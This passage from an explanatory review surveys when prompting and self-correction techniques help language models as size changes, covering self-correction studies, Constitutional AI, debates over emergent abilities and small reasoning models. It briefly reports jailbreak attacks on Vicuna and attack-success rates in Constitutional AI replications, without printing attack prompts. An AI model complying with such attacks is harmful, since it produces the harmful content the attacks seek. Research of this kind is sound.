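The models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. On GSM8K, GPT-4 got 13 fewer questions right after self-correction, and Llama 2 got 51 fewer, so having 70 billion parameters evidently didn't prevent the drop. The wrong options in the common-sense test are all somewhat relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems pushed it towards one of them.

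The same model sometimes gained accuracy from self-correction in one study and lost it in another. GPT-3.5 improved from 81.3% to 84.0% on GSM8K when Yang and colleagues just repeated the question. They think such differences in prompts partly explain the disagreement over whether self-correction works.

Another problem in the earlier work was a weak first prompt. In one task, where the model had to write a text that included a list of given words, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the revision prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

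The amount of compute also matters, because a model that reviews and revises writes several responses per question. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers. On GSM8K, the debate scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### Judging answers, by model size

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the judging step, since a model that can't tell which of its answers are right will replace some correct answers with wrong ones. They also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. One possible reason is that checking can be easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a search but checking it only takes looking for repeated numbers. Another possible reason is that a model picks each token partly at random,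 so it can make a mistake in a calculation it usually gets right.

Luo and colleagues measured the judging step alone. They collected answers to GSM8K problems, programming tasks, and questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, they took one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The models had to analyse each answer and then judge whether it was right. On mathematics and TruthfulQA, every base model of medium size or smaller scored close to 50%, and only the largest PaLM 2 did clearly better. On code, that model scored only 54%.

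These results understate what the models could do with ordinary answers, because Luo and colleagues chose questions on which the models were uncertain and wrong answers that the models often gave. The minimum model size needed could be much lower for average homework than for this benchmark. Google also gave the sizes of PaLM 2 only as labels from XXS to L, so the minimum can't be stated as a parameter count.

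When the PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but no size beat guessing on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in mathematics usually come from slips, which a model can catch when it checks its work, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA usually come from false beliefs, which the model still holds when it checks. The largest model did beat guessing on TruthfulQA when it judged answers from the shared collection, which fits this explanation.

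In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models' ability to judge their own answers relates to pretraining compute. They had base models write 128 answers to each question and score each answer once, then discarded the answers with low scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The models didn't revise their answers, so a positive gap shows only that a model's scores help identify which of its answers are correct.

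They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. If 60% of all answers to a question are right and 70% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%. These are the results for the Qwen1.5 family on GSM8K when the model wrote out its reasoning, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those with at least 8:

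| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap itself is nearly flat from 4 billion parameters upward. The relative gap grows, apart from a dip at 7 billion, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, which would be a gradual improvement with no jump. But the trend depends on how the model judges. When the models answered only "correct" or "incorrect", without reasoning, one way of filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 5.6. Two of the three instruction-tuned model families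 tested didn't show the trend.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but their results are less clear. The smallest Qwen1.5 model gained nothing from most methods. Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained 3 to 5 points from three of the methods without reasoning, though it lost 6.6 points with a stricter cut-off.

Song and colleagues used different models to write answers and judge them, and their results help explain why the gap doesn't simply grow with scale. The gap grew when they replaced only the judge with a stronger model. It shrank when they replaced only the writer with a stronger one, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to detect. Scaling up a model that judges its own answers therefore improves its judgment but also makes its errors subtler.

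The clearest size threshold appeared on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and 25.8% of the answers it kept were right. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing from this filtering. This is surprising because such a grid is simple to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the training text contained plenty of checked mathematics and very few checked Sudokus, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

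On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest. Song and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. But *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows a stage in between. They fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a plant that cures an imaginary disease. Every model learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before it could produce the right answer. With more training the difference usually disappeared, and faster in the larger models.

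A gap on facts therefore depends on how often the fact appeared in training, and a larger model can pass through this stage sooner. But Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to be checked. Self-correction requires a model to reject a wrong answer that it rated most likely, which is harder than rejecting one that someone else supplied.

### Small models with a reliable judge

A small model can judge its answers accurately and still fail at self-correction because it can't revise them well. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the Qwen1.5 family on questions about social stereotypes. The model with 1.8 billion parameters judged its answers almost perfectly but couldn't improve them, even when the researchers gave it the true verdict each time.

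Wang and colleagues link this result to depth. They prove that a transformer with N − 1 layers can use N rated attempts to produce a better one. In their experiments on artificial data, networks with 5 layers did much worse than those with 15. But the proof shows only that this many layers are enough, so a shallower network might manage in another way. The result for 1.8 billion parameters also comes from a single model family and one type of question.

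Training can improve the revising step. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Gemma with 7 billion. Most earlier small models had learned self-correction by distillation, from critiques that a stronger model wrote. Zhang and colleagues had the small models write their own:

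1. The model wrote ten solutions to each training problem.
2. It received a wrong solution together with a right one, and explained step by step where the wrong one failed.
3. The researchers discarded critiques that broke the required format or didn't lead the model to the right answer. For Llama on GSM8K, this left 14,499 of 56,843.
4. They fine-tuned the model to write such a critique and a corrected solution without seeing the right one.

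In a test that let the models revise only their wrong answers, fine-tuning raised the share they corrected on GSM8K from 4.0% to 14.0% for Llama and from 2.1% to 17.4% for Gemma. Since about 63% of Llama's first answers were wrong, revision in this setting would raise its accuracy by about 9 percentage points with fine-tuning and 2.5 without it.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the small models had to identify which answers to revise. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model as a judge. Llama's copy flagged only 19% of the answers, so it must have missed more than two thirds of the wrong ones. GPT-4 flagged 63% as the judge, which is close to the share that were actually wrong. With GPT-4 judging, Gemma gained an average of 8.3 points across five tests. A small model can therefore learn to correct mathematical errors, but in this experiment it still needed a stronger model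 to find them.

Yang and colleagues trained models to give the right final answer after seeing a question with either a right or a wrong first answer. The trained models spoiled fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones, whereas prompting alone had not achieved both. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for checking its work.

### Constitutional AI

Self-critique has also become a way to produce training data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, uses it to make a model less harmful without having humans label which answers are harmful. In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, critiques its answers against a list of written principles, and revises them. The developers then fine-tune the original model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the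 principles better. The developers use these choices to train another model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Both stages depend on the model recognising a harmful answer it has just written. This may be easier than finding a mistake in mathematics. A model trained only to be helpful can write a harmful answer because its training favoured compliance, even if it knows enough to see the harm. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they attacked Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, with prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests. The model nearly always judged its own answers correctly, and one round of checking and revising cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to 1% and of another from 91% to 29%. The revision was also easy, since the model only had to refuse.

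Anthropic designed the original method for a model with about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The method reduced the success of attacks by 40.8%, but it also made the model less helpful, as in the original work. The final version showed signs of collapse, the degeneration that can follow when a model trains on its own poor output. Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability. Testing one model at one size can't establish that, because the collapse could equally come from the training recipe. The drop in successful attacks shows that much of the method worked at this size.

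*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested only the critique and revision steps and found large differences among small models. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to spot the harm in their own answers, although they scored fairly well on a separate safety test. Llama 3.1 often spotted the harm but added a warning and left the harmful content in place. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did best and removed the harmful content completely in several categories. Here too, the step that fails depends on the model's training, so a minimum size wouldn't predict it.

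A model can improve its output without being able to judge it reliably. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information for an answer. On questions about age, the model correctly responded that the answer was unknown 58.6% of the time. This rose to 87.0% after instructions to avoid bias, and to 98.8% with feedback from a stronger model. In a separate exercise in removing toxic language, the model's revisions became less toxic, but when shown two of its own texts, it often couldn't pick the less toxic one. Much of the improvement seems to come from the instruction, which tells the model what kind of answer is wanted. Similarly, in the writing task, a fuller first prompt made self-correction unnecessary.

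### Newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that most gained from a prompted second pass. Two of the tests differ sharply in how easily an answer can be checked. In SAT problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form, with no simple way to check an answer. The table gives spoiled answers as a share of the answers that were right at first.

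| Model | SAT, before and after | Spoiled on SAT | Last Exam, before and after | Spoiled on Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.5% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.7% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27% |

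On SAT, the models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, and even Gemini 3 Pro improved from its starting score of 97%. The ceiling in the accounting therefore disappears when a model can check its answer reliably. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones and still scored higher. They had so few right answers to lose that almost any change can help, so these gains are poor evidence of self-critique. DeepSeek ended up at 20%, which is what random guessing would score on questions with five options. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the second pass with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, the comparison that debate had failed in 2023.

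The gains were smallest for Gemini Pro. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model either has few errors left or already corrects itself while it reasons, but they didn't test which. Current reasoning models often recheck their steps without being asked. A small gain from a prompted review may therefore mean that the model has already checked its work, just as asking a model to think step by step adds little if it does so anyway.

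This unprompted checking may not have started with reasoning models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by returning to the right value without comment. Models not trained to write long chains of thought did this too, so training for reasoning may strengthen an existing behavior.

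## How measurement shapes the size threshold

The measured gain of any technique depends partly on what the model does without it, as with prompted reviews of reasoning models. A size threshold also depends on how researchers score the answers, how many copies of each model they train, and whether they compare models by parameter count or another measure. Any of these choices can move a threshold, and some can create one where models improve smoothly.

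### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from the score. A model's loss, its average prediction error per token, falls smoothly as the model grows. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gets that token right with probability e^(−ℓ). Under exact-match scoring, an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right, so

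accuracy ≈ (e^(−ℓ))^L.

The compounding formula for reasoning steps also applies to the tokens of a single answer. Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, and the answer is a five-digit number with one token per digit.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct digit | Average wrong digits | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
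| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The number of wrong digits falls from the start, while accuracy stays near zero for the first two sizes and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. A researcher could easily conclude that models below 10 billion parameters can't do the task at all.

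Schaeffer and colleagues tested how measurement affects the size threshold, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell gradually. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

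They also examined a list of abilities that other researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. They also produced jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of size still produces a sudden jump if the benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a fixed mark.

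Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in their 2022 survey of emergent abilities, noting that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string exactly right. But multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets credit only when it rates the right option highest. Schaeffer's group therefore rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

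That result is less decisive than it seems, because a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answers. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random with full confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75, which is better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead tracked the probability that models gave to the right option on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. This measure is continuous, but it stayed flat and then began to rise at about the same point as accuracy.

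Wei, the survey's first author, replied further in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact match is often what people care about, since an answer of 37 to 15 + 23 is no use. He also shows that on one task, transcribing phonetic symbols, even the loss bends sharply. And he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth score measured on small models could predict when exact-match accuracy would rise sharply.

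Part of the dispute is about how big a jump must be to count as emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence divides the full range of 85 points by a typical step of 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below their cutoff, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude less than their title suggests, writing that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and that real ones may still exist.

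For techniques, the objection matters less, because the threshold is the size at which a difference changes sign. Wei gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example, since it does worse than direct answers in small models and much better in large ones. If a technique lowers a model's overall score, any rescaling that keeps higher scores above lower ones will still show a loss. A gentler scale can make the crossing look less dramatic but can't remove it. (Partial credit within each question is a different measurement, so it could change which condition comes out ahead.)

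A threshold at which a gain goes from zero to positive may be a product of how answers are scored. If a small model scores zero both with and without a technique, the technique may still have made its answers better without making any of them completely right.

### What counts as a direct answer

The gain from a chain of thought is measured against the model's score without one, but a model asked for only its final answer may reason in writing anyway. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between a technique and a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from doing this.

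Their study, from November 2026, measured how much it matters. They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered in three ways:

1. With a chain of thought, after a request to think step by step.
2. With a requested answer, after an instruction to give only the final answer and no working.
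3. With a forced answer. The researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

They repeated everything with 24 versions of the prompt, so an odd choice of words in one of them would have little effect.

Many models showed their working despite being told not to. One, asked for only the final answer to a question about dividing 10 by ⅔, wrote 84 tokens explaining how to multiply by the reciprocal. On both mathematics tests, an average of 43% of answers to such prompts ran past 16 tokens, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Another language model checked a sample and found a real reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers on mathematics and in at most 1% of the short ones.

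The long answers scored closer to chains of thought than to forced answers. On the same MATH-500 questions, long answers were right 38.0% of the time, chains of thought 46.9% and forced answers 17.7%. A requested answer is therefore often a partial chain of thought, and subtracting its score removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

The commercial model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, shows how large the error can be. It was the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics tests. On MATH-500, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. If long requested answers score like chains of thought and short ones like forced answers, then

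gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, and 0.21 × 16.0 gives 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured.

Ariel and colleagues then asked whether stronger models gain more from a chain of thought. The slope in the table is the extra gain for each additional point of accuracy without a chain of thought. The last two columns count the model series (each released by one developer in several sizes) in which the gain rose with size.

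| Test | Slope, requested | Slope, forced | Rose with size, requested | Rose with size, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 | 0.343 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 | 1.066 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 | 0.823 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, a model with 10 points more accuracy gained an extra 0.3 points when the comparison was with requested answers, and almost 11 by the other comparison. Comparing with requested answers makes the advantage of strong models look much smaller on all three tests. Yet on MATH-500, the gain rose with model size in more series under that comparison than under the other. These counts are rough because some series contain only two or three models, but they show that a model's strength and its parameter count can give opposite impressions of the same technique.

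Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, had similar results. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained 39 points over its requested answers and 61 over its forced ones. For a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters, the gains were 26 and 28 points. Size didn't predict how often these models reasoned unprompted, so no single correction for size would fix the problem.

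The choice of comparison even reversed the effect of few-shot prompting. The researchers put five example questions, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K problem. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when they requested the answer and rose by 2.9 points when they forced it. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the model was free to reason, it copied the short format and lost the benefit of its reasoning, which forcing the answer had already removed.

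On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples raised accuracy by 21.7 points when only answers in the requested format counted, but by only 1.4 points when correct answers in other formats counted too. The examples had mainly taught the models to follow the format, which required putting the answer in a box.

Forced answers also have a drawback, because beginning a model's reply for it can change more than how much it reasons. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters rarely reasoned when asked for only the answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked this way and 50.7% when researchers began its reply. But requested answers depend far more on the exact wording of the prompt. On GSM8K, rewording the one sentence that asks for the answer changed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs, compared with 1% when answers were forced.

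### Could this explain the 2022 results?

Unprompted reasoning probably didn't distort the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments, although they didn't force direct answers. Their ordinary prompt showed solved problems with only the answers, the format that nearly stopped unprompted reasoning in the 2026 study. The main models were also base models, which tend to continue a pattern in the prompt.

By this formula, if 4% of the largest PaLM model's direct answers had contained reasoning, its 39.0-point gain on GSM8K would have been 39.0 / 0.96, or 40.6 points, without that reasoning. Multiplying by 1 − w can't reverse the direction of an effect. If the larger models reasoned unprompted more often than the small ones, the experiments would have understated the advantage of size. This is an inference from newer, instruction-tuned models, because nobody seems to have counted the long answers in PaLM's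 output.

Unprompted reasoning better explains the opposite finding, that chain-of-thought prompting stops helping once models are strong enough. In many of the comparisons behind that claim, including the one by Meincke's group at Wharton, the baseline prompts simply asked for the answer, so the strong models may already have been reasoning.

### Luck in training

Before training, a model's parameters are random numbers, and developers shuffle the order of the training text. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so each point on a graph of ability against size normally comes from a single seed.

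In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. By picking particular seeds, the researchers could draw a graph with a sudden jump or one with a nearly straight line from the same experiment.

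Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a threshold. The chance that both succeed or both fail is 42%, and the chance that only the small model succeeds is 9%.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created them. There was also a real minimum size. Successful models appeared abruptly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs at that size still failed. A graph of typical models would therefore put the threshold well above the smallest size at which a model can learn the task.

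Training 200 copies of a large language model would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two Qwen2.5 models and replaced their last layers with random numbers. They did this 80 times for each model and retrained every copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they had failed to learn the answer format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or more.

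The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The proportion of exam questions also mattered. At 5%, almost every small copy failed, and above 20% they all learned the format.

The same kind of luck affects ordinary pretraining. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of language models with ten training runs available at each size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smallest models, which start at 14 million parameters, learned to do this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average.

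In each model that succeeded, the ability appeared abruptly, at the same time as the copying patterns of induction heads. The researchers took a model saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns they would have just after it, which recovered most of the improvement. The jump was a real change inside the network, but its timing depended on the random seed, as did whether it happened at all in small models.

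Nobody has tested chain-of-thought prompting in large models using several training runs at each size. PaLM's threshold between 8 and 62 billion parameters rests on one run per size, so it could partly reflect luck. Testing the same trained model with and without the technique removes some of that luck, but an unlucky run might still produce a model that lacks the skill that written steps require.

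### Loss in place of size

Two models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text. Pretraining loss, the error a model still makes when it predicts its training text, reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller ones, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On each of 12 tests, the scores plotted against loss fell on nearly one curve, whatever the size of the model. A small model trained for longer did as well as a large one trained for less time if both had the same loss.

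Accuracy improved from the beginning on eight of the tests. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly past that point. So a threshold remains, but many combinations of parameters and training text can reach it. The GSM8K prompts always included chains of thought, so the result shows when written reasoning begins to produce right answers, but not when it begins to beat answering directly.

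The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text, tokenizer and architecture. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss. Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly fell on a common curve of their own. Loss can therefore help compare models of different sizes within a family, but not models from different families. The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues had also plotted MMLU accuracy against a measure of loss for Gopher and Chinchilla. The graph looked much like the one for compute, because loss and compute were correlated in those models.

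Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder share their pretraining, but asking them to think step by step helped one and hurt the other.

### Thresholds that survive

*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of score, data and prompt, and if a known mechanism explains it. Of the thresholds reported for techniques, the one for chain-of-thought prompting on word problems meets these criteria best. As PaLM's size increased, the gain went from about zero to clearly positive with the same questions and scoring. The direct answers probably contained little reasoning. LaMDA and GPT-3 changed in the same direction, so one lucky training run can't explain the pattern. The threshold's position is much less certain, because it depends on the training text and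 possibly on the seed.

The claim that a chain of thought harms small models is weaker. Part of the harm in the smallest LaMDA model may have come from unfinished answers. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of newer models, and the smallest model lost accuracy with a chain of thought in zero to three of them, depending on the test and the comparison.

Following reversed labels also passes this test fairly well. The answer is one of two labels, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning. In both PaLM and Llama, larger models followed the reversed labels more often, though not at the same sizes.

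The evidence for the remaining thresholds is poor. On GSM8K, whether few-shot prompting helped or hurt depended on how the researchers obtained the direct answer. The apparent minimum size also depends on the prompt's wording in studies of self-correction, and on the experiment's sensitivity in studies of reinforcement learning.

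## Lowering the threshold without a larger model

Wei and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that the size of the smallest model known to benefit from instruction fine-tuning soon dropped from 68 billion parameters to 11 billion. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

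A threshold that falls this far can't depend on size alone. Size may partly stand in for what a model has learned. When every model in a family trains on the same text, the larger ones learn more from it, so a technique that needs a certain skill will seem to need a certain size. To separate the two, researchers can keep the size fixed and change what the model learns. The survey cites a case where models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute learned a grammatical rule only when it appeared often enough in the training text.

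### Reasoning below a billion parameters

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained reasoning models with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters. The largest solves 15.5% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, averaged over 64 runs. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would get almost none of them right. In 2022, the smallest LaMDA model that gained from a chain of thought had 68 billion parameters, and it was solving much easier word problems.

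The training had four stages:

1. The model read 4 trillion tokens. The researchers estimated how much each source of text improved predictions about code, mathematics and general knowledge, and gave more weight to the useful sources. In the second half, the share of mathematical web pages from one collection rose from 7% to 23%.
2. It read another 200 billion tokens, increasingly mathematics and code, while learning to match the predictions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.
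3. The researchers fine-tuned it on 866,000 examples of following instructions.
4. They fine-tuned it on 6.2 million examples of long reasoning in mathematics, science and programming.

The paper contrasts the MobileLLM model's score of 15.5% with 0.6% for OLMo 2, an open model with 1.48 billion parameters, and emphasises the choice of pretraining text. But the standard OLMo model hadn't gone through the fourth stage. On MATH-500, the finished MobileLLM model scores 74.0% and the standard OLMo model 19.2%. When the researchers gave early versions of both models one pass through the same reasoning examples, the scores were 57.8% and 53.0%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the reasoning examples. The pretraining text mattered too, since SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached only 41.4% after the same fine-tuning.

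Size still made a large difference within the MobileLLM family. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the last two stages.

| Parameters | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 360 million | 39.4 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 28.4 |
| 950 million | 61.6 | 67.5 | 26.8 | 74.0 |

On GSM8K, the final training lowered the scores of the two smaller models and raised that of the largest, another sign reversal. Part of the loss may come from the prompts, which included worked examples in the tests before this training but not in those after it. On MATH-500, all three models improved, but the largest gained 47 points and the smallest less than 2. Good training data lowered the threshold far below the model sizes needed in 2022 but did not remove it.

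The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent and smaller model, which a team at Alibaba built for phones and smart glasses. It has 300 million parameters and takes up 173 megabytes. The team reports that it follows instructions better than other open models of its size and even several with 500 million parameters. The team also found that the arrangement of the parameters matters. At the same total size, a network with 28 layers did clearly better than one with 16, but 36 layers brought no further improvement.

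### Two models of the same size

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

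The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than the small Llama model, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Size helped, since the larger Llama showed more of these habits than the small one, but the larger model still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

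To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. After learning from solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen or more. It stayed at about 30 to 35% with either of two control versions that contained no reasoning, one with the reasoning space left empty and the other with placeholder tokens filling it to the usual length.

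Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Llama therefore needed to start trying one approach, checking it and switching to another, but it didn't need Claude to show it how to solve the problems. Once Llama did this, reinforcement learning could reward the attempts that succeeded. In the version with all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two faded.

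Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the habits, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. Further pretraining on the pages with the habits let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning, while the other pages helped little. The results cover only Countdown, which rewards trial and error more than many tasks do, so other habits may matter elsewhere.

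### More mathematics or more parameters

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at different points in pretraining. This raised the GSM8K score of the copy saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. Pretraining that copy had taken about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used for the smallest LaMDA model that gained from a chain of thought.

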